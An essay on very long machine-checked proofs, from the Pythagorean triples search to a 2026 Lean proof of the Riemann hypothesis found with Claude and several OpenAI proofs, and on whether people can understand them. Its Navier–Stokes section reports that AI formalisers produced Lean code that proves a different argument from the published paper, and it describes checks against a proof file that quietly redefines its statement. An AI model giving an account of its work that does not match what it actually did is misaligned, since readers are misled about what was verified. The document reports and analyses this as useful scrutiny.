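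A person can take in about 2 gigabytes in a lifetime, so reading the record would take about 95,000 lifetimes if every bit counted as information. Compressed to 14 terabytes, it would still take more than 6,000. The researchers instead published a 68-gigabyte certificate that stores only how they split the problem. Reading the certificate would take about 32 lifetimes, but it is not a shorter proof, because a computer must first use it to rebuild the full record, which takes 13,000 processor-hours, before the checking can begin.

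Someone who accepts the result must still trust the checker and the short program that turned the question into logical formulas. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) removed most of the need to trust the checker. It describes a checker with a formal proof of correctness, which verified a rebuilt, 389-terabyte version of the proof in 2,608 processor-days. The guarantee did not cover the translation into formulas until 2017, when Luís Cruz-Filipe and Peter Schneider-Kamp formalised that step too.

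### Why 7,825?

Heule and colleagues found a partial reason. Once the colour of 2,520 is chosen, the same 2,304 numbers have fixed colours in every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824. Two of them, 5,180 and 5,865, always share a colour, say red. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², the number 7,825 would have to be blue. But 625 and 7,800 are then always blue, and 625² + 7,800² is also 7,825², so 7,825 would have to be red.

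A schoolchild can follow this explanation of why 7,825 can't be given either colour if those four colours are fixed, but it doesn't explain why they are fixed. In 2016, the only reason Heule and colleagues could give for that was the search. They called proofs of this kind "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, and asked whether a human-readable proof exists or whether the enormous list of cases is the best possible.

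A reader can learn much more from the four-colour proof. Someone who understands discharging can try it on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The total charge there is 0 instead of 12, so no country has to end up with a positive charge, and the argument fails. It should fail, because some maps on a torus need seven colours. Someone who had only run Gonthier's proof through Coq would know that the theorem is true but could not explain why the argument fails on a torus. Even an expert cannot explain why those particular 633 configurations are enough.

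A reader can also understand how the Pythagorean search works, but the method has little to do with Pythagorean triples. People could use the same software to search for a timetable or a fault in a computer chip. Someone who understands the method thoroughly still doesn't know which number would replace 7,825 if there were three colours.

Why the colouring must fail somewhere and why it fails exactly at 7,825 are also separate questions, which may have very different answers. For sums x + y = z, Issai Schur proved in 1916, in a page or two, that any fixed number of colours must eventually fail, but his proof does not give the exact point. Heule showed in 2017 that the last possible number for five colours is 160, with a proof ten times the size of the Pythagorean one. A conceptual proof that two colours must eventually fail for Pythagorean triples might therefore not explain 7,825. As a step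 towards such a proof, Nikos Frantzikinakis, Oleksiy Klurman and Joel Moreira proved in 2023 that with any finite number of colours, at least two members of some Pythagorean triple must match.

### Whether every truth has a short reason

A counting argument shows that some truths have no short reason. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁸⁰ programs shorter than 980 bits, so programs that short can produce fewer than one string in a million. For almost any string, the shortest complete account of its digits is therefore about as long as the string.

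In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin turned this into a result about proof. He showed that every consistent formal system has a limit L such that the system cannot prove that any particular string needs a program longer than L. If it could, a program shorter than L could search through all the proofs until it found one, then print the string, which would contradict the proof. Nearly all sufficiently long strings need programs longer than L, so such statements are nearly always true, but the system can never prove them.

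Unlike those strings, the number 7,825 can be found by a short program, which tries every colouring of longer and longer lists of numbers but is far too slow to run in practice. If there is no short reason why the number is 7,825, it is because no shortcut through that work exists. Logicians cannot yet rule out a shortcut, either here or for the four-colour theorem. Appel and Haken thought it conceivable that every correct proof of their theorem would need calculations too long for people, which would make it a new type of theorem.

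Heule and colleagues raise the possibility that every colouring of the positive integers with finitely many colours contains a Pythagorean triple of a single colour, but that each number of colours needs its own search. The searches would grow so quickly that the general statement would have no proof in standard set theory, even though each individual case would have one.

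## The 2026 machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The record of the Pythagorean search is long because a computer had to rule out billions of cases. The machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also long, but it is a connected argument that relies on general theorems, as most published proofs do, so mathematicians had good reason to expect a much shorter version. Volunteers checked the proof within a day of its release in November 2026, and four days later a team at Anthropic had a version less than 1% as long, but mathematicians are still working to understand the proof.

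### What the hypothesis says about primes

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. Near a number n, about one number in ln n is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a billion, that is about one in 21. Adding up these shares gives an estimate of 50,849,235 primes below a billion, only 1,701 more than the true count of 50,847,534. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, the error below a billion can't be more than about 26,000, and the error for primes below x grows hardly any faster than √x. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that this is the best possible limit on the error.

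Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 about a function called ζ (zeta). For s greater than 1, ζ(s) is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) shows how Leonhard Euler rewrote this sum as a product with one factor for each prime, which is why ζ carries information about primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and he guessed that every other zero has real part 1/2. Each of those other zeros adds a wave to the error in the estimated number of primes up to x, and the wave grows like x raised to the power of the zero's real part. A zero with real part 3/4 would add a wave that grows like x^(3/4), which is about 180 times √x when x is a billion.

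The 2026 proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is the same claim about a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to count primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37.

### The release, and a joke about its length

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. The archive contained 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines (Fukui, 2026, *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*). The note did not contain the proof, and there was no paper. Alpöge explained that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument and thought it wrong to post an enormous unreadable document.

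In a footnote, Alpöge remarked that he had amused himself by going past 250,000 pages. Journalists took this as the length of the proof in prose. For example, Han (2026), in *黎曼猜想被AI证明了？* ("Has AI proved the Riemann hypothesis?"), reported that Claude had written more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge had not published them. On 23 November Alpöge wrote on X that the figure was a "joke". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him explaining that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, "so I went off the Lean to lengthmaxx". Alpöge seems to mean that he generated text from the Lean code and made it as long as he could. According to Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, he also apologised for the confusion and admitted that the code was full of rubbish, but pointed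 out that it compiles.

Landymore then gives the real length as 60,000 pages, but doesn't quote Alpöge for that number. Neither page count is good evidence of how long the argument is. Anyone can count the lines of Lean, but even that count depends heavily on how Claude writes. Fukui notes that in September 2026 Claude completed a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in more than thirteen million lines. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor's proof of that theorem filled one issue of a journal in 1995, though it relies on a great deal of earlier work. So a proof that people can read and teach may still take millions of lines when Claude formalises it.

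### How volunteers checked it in a day

Anthropic had sold its first shares to the public on 19 November, and Han reports that the timing led people to suspect a publicity stunt. Alpöge called the timing horrible. But anyone with a large enough computer can check a Lean proof, so nobody had to trust his motives.

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by an AI system, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four:

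1. **Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean?** The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in both Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** A dishonest file could define its own "zeta function" that is never zero, so that the theorem would be true for a trivial reason. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement.
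4. **Could the proof exploit a fault in Lean?** Volunteers exported the raw proof and ran it through Lean's kernel and several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is sound.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks with help from an AI coding tool. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. A second kernel accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on. A fault in one checker could let a false proof through, but several independently written checkers are very unlikely to share the same fault.

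J. L. Nielsen objected that some conditions inside the proof are vacuous, meaning that everything satisfies them. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) responds with an independent audit of the archive. A vacuous condition can make a lemma useless, since showing that something satisfies it provides no information. But if a later step needed that information, the kernel would reject the step. A vacuous condition could mislead readers about the final result only if it appeared in the statement itself or in the definitions the statement uses.

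### The lines a person must read

Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the part that no checker can verify, which is nineteen lines of statements, or twenty-four with the list of axioms. The definition of the Riemann hypothesis requires every complex number where ζ equals zero to have real part 1/2, with separate clauses exempting the negative even numbers and 1.

Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0. The clause about 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, but in Lean every function must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's construction, which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built and described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), gives an arbitrary value of about −0.977. Loeffler's first formal statement had no clause about 1, until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the danger that, if this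 value were 0, the statement would be false regardless of how the primes are distributed. Since the value isn't 0, the clause makes no difference, but a reader can't tell that from the statement alone.

The statements about Dirichlet L-functions came with the release, so fewer people had examined them in advance. They cover zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make the general version false, because some L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. A number theorist can read all this in minutes, which is far less work than refereeing a proof. But someone who doesn't know where the zeros are could easily miss a wrong inequality sign.

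### How the argument works

Alpöge and Claude started from a proof of a similar theorem. *Bernhard Riemann* (2026) mentions that André Weil proved an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite fields, which concerns the number of solutions to equations. Sergei Stepanov later found a more elementary proof. He built a polynomial that is zero at every solution, as are its first several derivatives. This repeated vanishing is called *multiplicity*, and it limits the number of solutions. If a polynomial of degree 100 vanishes ten times over at each solution, there can be at most ten. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so it was hard to see what could replace multiplicity in a proof about ordinary primes.

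The replacement is a long chain of *theta lifts*. A theta lift turns an automorphic form, which is a highly symmetric function, into another with different symmetries. Claude suggested using about √x lifts for a sum over primes up to x. Alpöge singled out this suggestion as the one that would astonish other mathematicians.

The number theorist Baiying Liu sets out the steps in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In simplified form, they are:

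1. Take a weighted sum over the primes up to x, and let R be the amount by which it exceeds its expected value.
2. Build a large family of automorphic forms, pass them through a chain of m lifts, and combine the results into a determinant, a single number that measures the volume they span.
3. Estimate the determinant from above. The logarithm of this estimate contains the term −mR, so the larger R is, the smaller the determinant must be.
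4. Estimate it from below. The determinant comes from quantities that behave like whole numbers, and a whole number other than 0 has size at least 1.
5. Compare the two estimates. If the logarithm of the determinant is at least 0 and at most E − mR, where E stands for all the other terms, then R is at most E/m. Since m is about √x, R is at most about 1/√x, apart from factors that grow very slowly.
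6. Suppose ζ had a zero with real part greater than 1/2. Then R would exceed this limit for some large x, so there is no such zero. A symmetry of ζ rules out zeros on the other side of the line.

In Liu's version, m is a power of two just above √x, so it is 1,024 when x is a million. If the chain were shorter, with m only about the cube root of x and the other terms unchanged, R would be at most about x^(−1/3). That would rule out only zeros with real part greater than 2/3, a weaker result known as a quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

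Nobody can verify steps 2 to 4 from the outline, and they make up nearly all of the proof. In Liu's text the arithmetic takes 600 pages and the conclusion about zeros takes about seven. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides the Lean version similarly, into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn it into the theorem. Machines have checked those two steps separately, with the estimate as an assumption. A reader can therefore study the short part properly while taking the long part on trust.

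### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Hundreds of people joined the Lean community's online forum to discuss the proof, at one point crashing the server. According to a Science report summarised by Wang (2026) in *全球数学界继续用AI攻克黎曼猜想* ("Mathematicians worldwide continue to tackle the Riemann hypothesis with AI"), several groups, mostly using AI, then began deleting redundant code. Buzzard told Science that in places the model takes a long detour and derives a great deal that the proof doesn't need. Rohan Arun, a technology entrepreneur in San Francisco, organised more than 100 collaborators and a swarm of AI agents, who removed about half a million lines.

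Some of this work tidied the code without shortening the argument. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (2026) cites a proposal by Arun to remove 28,169 "thin wrappers" and merge 93,601 files into 20,258. Merging files makes an archive easier to handle, but a reader must still follow the same steps.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, overtook the volunteers with a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines, and the compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code (112,827 lines in all, by Fukui's count). The next day Rubinstein reported that six kernels had accepted the compact edition after a five-hour run. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who checked both editions, noted a small remaining gap, which is that he had not formally checked that the statements in the original and the rewriting are equivalent. The two use different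 versions of Mathlib, which share the main definitions but differ in some lower-level ones.

The mathematician Emily Riehl was glad that amateurs could contribute to research at this level, but found the lack of transparency about the discovery disturbing. Volunteers could not compete with Anthropic's staff, who had the strongest models and enormous computing power, but they could check and simplify whatever the company released.

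| Version | Lines | Reading time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 million | about 47,000 hours |
| Readable edition | 300,000 | about 830 hours |
| Compact edition | 76,000 | about 210 hours |

Reading the original would take about 24 working years of 2,000 hours, or a tenth of a person's waking life. That is just about possible, unlike reading the 200-terabyte Pythagorean proof. But someone who read all the Lean code still wouldn't see the full trace, because a single line can call a procedure that searches for many elementary inferences.

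For the same reason, fewer lines can be harder to read. In Lean, a person can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even in about four lines, by writing the numbers as 2m and 2n, adding them, taking out the factor 2, and concluding that the sum is twice m + n. The person can also prove it in one line that calls *omega*, a built-in procedure for arithmetic with whole numbers. That line takes less time to read, but it doesn't show why the sum is even. If each line of the compact edition takes more than about 40 seconds to work out, the readable edition is quicker to read even though it is four times as long.

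A reader could confirm every line of the proof and still not understand it. Each line shows that one statement follows from others, but the reader also has to know why the proof needs it. For example, someone could verify all the lines about theta lifts without noticing that the length of the chain produces the 1/2 in the theorem.

### Written accounts

People began writing explanations almost at once:

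- **21 November.** Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof for the zeta function, written with three AI systems. The next day he expanded it to 265 pages and worked through the simplest case in full. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses that it doesn't prove.
- **End of November.** Liu posted what its abstract calls a complete written account, with 694 pages before the references. It follows Sernau's readable edition but cites only published mathematics and never refers to the Lean code.
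- **1 December.** Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, gave a talk on the proof. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the department's main lecture theatre to hear it.
- **2 December.** Olga Holtz posted a paper with a promising title. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that needs an estimate of the prime sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on.

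Holtz's derivation is short partly because it leaves out the hardest part. She states in her abstract that she does not derive the arithmetic bound, and Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses leave a similar gap. Both texts clarify how the theorem follows from the estimate, but a reader must still consult Lean or Liu to learn why the estimate holds.

Liu's account is therefore the most important of these texts, if it is right. A referee who spent a 2,000-hour working year on it could give each of its 694 pages almost three hours. But the kernels checked Sernau's code, not Liu's prose, and the translation could have introduced an error. Torres describes a paper in which Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. AI systems also helped Liu with drafting, reasoning and checking references, and Liu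 thanks a reader for pointing out an error. Experts still have to read the text like any other long manuscript, although they can compare a doubtful step with a formal proof.

On 29 November, Liu and AxiomMath, a company that builds AI systems for mathematics, independently released preprints that use the method to extend the result to the zeta functions of two large families of number systems. They used the same basic strategy but reached the second family by different routes. Applying an idea to a new case is normally good evidence of understanding, but it is weaker evidence when an AI system may have done much of the work. A better test would be whether a mathematician can say, without AI help, which steps of the proof had to change for the new case.

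### A human draft released on the same day

Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Masullo said it represented twelve years of work, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Professor Releases Draft Claiming General Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026). Vakil had planned another year of editing and review, and the number theorist Brian Conrad had already been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of various AI models.

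Masullo wrote his draft for people to read, but after experts had spent months reading it, nobody could say with confidence that it was correct. Experts can take a long time to decide whether a problem in a 940-page draft is fatal or can be repaired. Mathematicians were confident within a day that Alpöge's proof was correct, although nobody could explain it.

Formalisation can help with this. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist and amateur mathematician, submitted a long paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer doubted the proof but did not look for the error, and suggested formalising it in Lean. Fukui had never used Lean but tried it with AI help, and the attempt exposed a claim that the manuscript relied on but never proved. Fukui also learned something about the mathematics, because stating the missing claim exactly showed what remained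 to be done.

### Whether an unintelligible proof is worth having

In a 1991 interview, Weil said that when he was young he had hoped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Later he had hoped to read and understand a proof, and now he would be "quite content just to learn that a proof exists". The Lean release would have met only this last hope.

De Toffoli and Duede find the machine proof unsatisfying in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true, which mathematicians could then share and build on. Proofs also let people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle readers could check the argument themselves. A machine can check a formal proof that nobody understands. De Toffoli and Duede therefore want mathematicians to reconsider what they value in proofs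 and to require that a proof be intelligible, shareable and a source of insight, which would mean that what Alpöge released on 20 November was not a proof.

Their point about trust is the weaker part of this argument. Anyone can rerun the kernels without trusting Anthropic, but they still have to trust computers, as Tymoczko had already noted of the four-colour proof. De Toffoli and Duede also accept that mathematicians must trust one another about tools outside their own fields, and few readers of Liu's account will be able to check every theorem it cites.

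Their argument about insight is stronger. A person who has only run the kernels knows that the hypothesis is true but can't say why the chain of lifts works, or whether the same method might solve other problems.

Still, "empty" is too strong. Mathematicians had proved many results by assuming the Riemann hypothesis. Xu Wenqiang, a mathematician at Tsinghua University whom Han interviewed, points out that those results now hold unconditionally, and nobody has to understand the new proof to benefit from them. Fukui takes the more moderate position that machines can take over from referees in checking whether a proof establishes its statement, but that people must still choose the right statement beforehand and work out afterwards why it is true.

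Other mathematicians expect to extract the ideas fairly soon. Shing-Tung Yau, a Fields medallist, told Han that he expects people to understand the whole proof within five years. He argues that research goes faster once people know a statement is true, and that the AI system combined methods people had already thought of. James Maynard, another Fields medallist, thinks AI will probably first compress the proof to a manageable size. People will then grasp the overall idea, he expects, which may let them simplify the proof further. Scott Aaronson also expects the work to take years.

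Early progress favours Yau. Within ten days the proof went from 17 million lines of code to a very long manuscript in ordinary mathematical prose. But AI systems did much of the shortening and some of the writing, so this speed is better evidence that a shorter account exists than that people understand it. If the proof mostly combines known methods, as Yau's second reason holds, specialists should be able to learn it without acquiring a wholly new concept, but they may also gain fewer new ideas from it than they hoped. Xu said on 21 November that he was not yet sure how many original ideas of historic importance the proof contains.

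## Experts reading other AI proofs

One proof with 17 million lines of code can't show whether AI proofs are generally hard to follow. AI systems settled several other well-known problems in 2026. Experts could explain two of those proofs within weeks, but at first nobody seems to have read a third proof in full.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026, six weeks before Alpöge released his proof, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), one result stood out, a proof of the *quasi-Riemann hypothesis*. This hypothesis states that the real parts of the zeros of ζ never exceed some fixed number below 1. The full Riemann hypothesis makes that number 1/2, and OpenAI's two papers prove the weaker statement with 7/8 and 11/12. Until then, nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily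 close to 1.

With a limit of 7/8, the estimated count of primes with up to 100 digits is off by at most about one part in 10¹⁰, ignoring slowly growing factors. Under the full hypothesis, the error is at most about one part in 10⁴⁷. But many applications only need the error to be smaller than x by a factor of some fixed power of x, and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

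By 19 October, according to Quanta, human experts had unpacked the proof, which they had not done for other recent AI proofs. It needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that any such proof would. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". He and Radziwiłł had developed some of its techniques while working on a different problem.

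The general strategy is easiest to see in a shorter version by Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*. It relies on the Möbius function μ(n), which is 1 if n is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if the number is odd, and 0 if some prime divides n more than once. If ζ had a zero with real part 0.9, the sum of μ(n) up to x would reach about x^0.9 for some large values of x. A proof that the sum is always smaller than that therefore rules out the zero. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

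1. Build one large sum that contains the Möbius sum and many similar sums, each multiplied by a different repeating pattern of complex numbers.
2. Show that the large sum is small. A standard formula rewrites it in terms of *Gauss sums*, which add up evenly spaced points on a circle with certain weights, and a known symmetry limits the result.
3. Show that the similar sums are small when added together. A published theorem limits how many of them can have zeros far to the right.
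4. What remains is the Möbius sum, so it must be small too.

OpenAI's proof uses cubic Gauss sums, which belong to a number system that includes the cube roots of 1. Ji replaces them with quartic ones and works with the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. He also treats one function instead of a family, and cites a published theorem instead of deriving the estimates for step 3 separately. His proof is shorter, but its result is much weaker, with a limit of 599/600. Being able to replace a central part of a proof and say how this weakens the result is good evidence of understanding.

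Other follow-up papers are harder to interpret. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lowered the 7/8 limit within a week of the announcement, but OpenAI's Codex helped to draft the paper and search for better limits. *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes the 7/8 result without examining its proof, and uses it to lower the upper limit on another quantity connected with the zeros of ζ from 0.2 to about 0.14.

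On 23 October, Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reported that Dunn believed the 11/12 paper was correct, but that he and others were still trying to find out why its arguments work and how far the method extends.

It was also lucky that two of the people who had invented the proof's tools were available and keen to read it. Most manuscripts in the October release had no such advantage. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) counts 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of problems. Some manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long, and Xie warns that readers may have to trace the central idea across many sections to find it. About half the manuscripts were unverified when OpenAI released them, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

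Xie examined 38 of the 372 groups and often found established methods in new settings, but found no new theory on the scale of the great twentieth-century ones. If that holds for the rest, specialists could read most of the release without first learning a new field. But Xie chose famous problems, had an AI system do the first reading of each, and did not check the proofs.

### The unit distance conjecture

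In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows hardly any faster than n. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample, which Quanta Magazine calls the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Nine mathematicians then published a simplified proof, about four pages long, with their comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

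The construction grew out of Erdős's best example, a square grid. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², each point well inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65, counting all the directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns that distance into 1. Using a number with more prime factors of the right kind gives each point more neighbours. For example, 5 gives 8 neighbours, 5 × 13 gives 16, and 5 × 13 × 17 gives 32.

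The model treated the grid points as numbers of the form a + bi and replaced them with larger and larger number systems. In a larger system, a single prime such as 101 can split into more factors. Each factor adds a choice, so the number of neighbours grows exponentially with the size of the system. Other quantities counteract this growth, but mathematicians have known since the 1960s how to build an infinite series of systems that limits them.

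The nine mathematicians' version gives at least n^(1+ε) pairs, with ε about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The factor n^ε doesn't reach 2 until n has about 5 × 10³⁶ digits, so nobody could draw the counterexample. People can still understand it, and within weeks they had substantially improved the result.

Reading the proof closely also showed where it was more complicated than necessary. The model used many primes, but Will Sawin noticed that one is enough. The model also used number systems built up in steps of three. Steps of two are slightly simpler, and Alon and colleagues could not tell why the model didn't use them.

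A proof can be hard to find but easy to follow. Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, points out that to find this one, a person would have had to spend a long time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something Erdős believed, think that other number systems were worth exploring, and know the relevant algebra. Few people met all four conditions. Bloom adds that some geometers may be disappointed by how little they learn from the proof, because it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. The lack of such tools is also part of the reason specialists could read it so quickly.

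Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For this proof, the first hint might be "look for a counterexample" and the second to generalise the grid. Sawin suggested a third hint, to try number systems of increasing size without letting the primes grow. Gowers guesses that the full list is short, though he says he is speculating. A reader without an expert's background would need a much longer list.

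The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, but people used Codex to improve the exposition before the mathematicians read it.

### A paper that doesn't match its formal proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time if a smooth outside force drives it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, and that formalising and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI published the formal proof with a 166-page paper. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) gives the length of the formal proof as 616,000 lines, while *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives about 230,000. The archive containing the formal proof also includes a proof about the related Euler equations, which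 may explain the difference.

Gamburd, a mathematician at the City University of New York, wrote soon afterwards that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole paper. He contrasted the paper with earlier AI-assisted work in the same area by Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster explained the main ideas of that work to Terence Tao in half an hour by phone.

Relying on Lean for certainty while studying the paper at leisure is risky, because Lean may have checked a different proof from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) describe an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression is 1. When they asked for this proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x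 + 1), and Lean accepted a correct proof of a true theorem, although the written proof was still wrong.

They found two mismatches of a subtler kind in the Navier–Stokes proof:

- **A weaker lemma.** One lemma limits how sharply the solution of an auxiliary equation can vary. To control a given number of its derivatives, the paper needs four more derivatives of the input, but the Lean version needs five. The two proofs add up different series.
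- **A different estimate.** The paper's limit on a term involving pressure depends on one measure of the flow. Lean's limit also depends on a second. The paper cites a published theorem at this point, whereas the Lean proof avoids it and combines more basic facts.

Such mismatches arise easily from the way AI systems formalise proofs. A system starts with a correct formal statement of the theorem, uses the written proof as a guide, and revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it. The kernel checks only that the code proves the statement, so if a written step is wrong or awkward to formalise, the system can succeed by using a different argument. Translating the Lean code back into prose wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would have to check the translation.

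Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper contains a mistake, and both mismatches concern supporting estimates rather than the main construction. The paper may explain well why the theorem holds, but it does not accurately describe the argument that Lean checked. The same distinction matters when an AI system explains its own decisions. The paper could contain a false lemma even though the theorem is certain, and Lean's check would not reveal the error to a mathematician who used that lemma in other work.

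They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. That result covers all possible texts, so a specialist can still compare one paper with one formal proof. They made this comparison for two passages and found it delicate and very time-consuming.

### How AI proofs differ from Euclid's

The cases so far are famous results, each with its own history. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They asked three AI models to prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only Euclid's starting assumptions, his definitions and the propositions already established. Claude Opus 4.6 did this three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. They compared the AI proofs with those in Thomas Heath's English edition of Euclid.

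Their main measure was the overlap between the statements that two proofs cite. If one proof cites A, B and C and another cites B, C and D, they share two of four statements, so the overlap is 0.5. The average overlap was 0.68 between two runs of Opus but only 0.37 between Opus and Euclid.

| Proofs by | Average length in words | Citations of definitions and starting assumptions | Proofs that take a different route from Euclid's |
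|---|---|---|---|
| Euclid (Heath's edition) | 314 | 13% | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 568 | 40% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 702 | 40% | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 375 | 48% | 35% |

Li and colleagues call this style "building from the ground up". To prove one proposition about ratios, Euclid assumes the opposite and cites three earlier theorems to reach a contradiction. The AI proof starts from the definition of proportion and works forward. Opus took a different route from Euclid's for 10% of his shortest proofs and 69% of his longest. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions made almost no difference.

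Some of these figures exaggerate the contrast. Two runs of the same model should resemble each other, though the researchers report that different models also agreed more with one another than with Euclid. Heath often doesn't cite obvious definitions, so part of the gap between 13% and 40% reflects how thoroughly each side cites its sources. More seriously, nobody tested whether the AI proofs were harder to read. A proof that starts from definitions is longer, but it might suit a beginner who hasn't learned the intermediate theorems.

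It is also unclear whether the pattern extends to research. The unit distance proof depends on advanced theorems that the model could cite, and GPT-6 Astra's Euclid proofs are only slightly longer than the originals. But Ji shortened the quasi-Riemann proof partly by citing a published theorem, and the models in this study tended to miss shortcuts like this.

### Linking prose to a formal proof

A formal proof can also help people understand a written one. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) built a tool that generates a Lean version of a written proof and links the two step by step. Readers can choose a number, see each step worked out for that number, trace which earlier facts a step uses, and try a number that breaks the theorem's assumptions.

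The researchers tested the tool on 16 computer science undergraduates. Each student spent 15 minutes on a pair of theorems with the tool and 15 minutes on another pair with the written proofs and the Gemini chatbot. They then answered four questions about each pair from memory. Their answers averaged 2.59 out of 3 after using the tool and 1.67 after using the chatbot. An instructor who did not know which was which also compared the students' descriptions of the proofs, and preferred those written after using the tool in 77.5% of comparisons for one pair of theorems and 90% for the other.

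One theorem was that n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 is always a square. To prove it, let p be the product of the outer numbers, n(n + 3). The product of the inner numbers is then p + 2, so the whole expression is p(p + 2) + 1, which equals (p + 1)². When the researchers asked how to generalise this, a student who had used the tool gave the correct answer, that the added constant must change with the spacing between the numbers. For numbers two apart, the constant is 16, and 1 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 16 is 121, or 11². A student who had used the chatbot kept the 1, which gives 106, and that is not a square.

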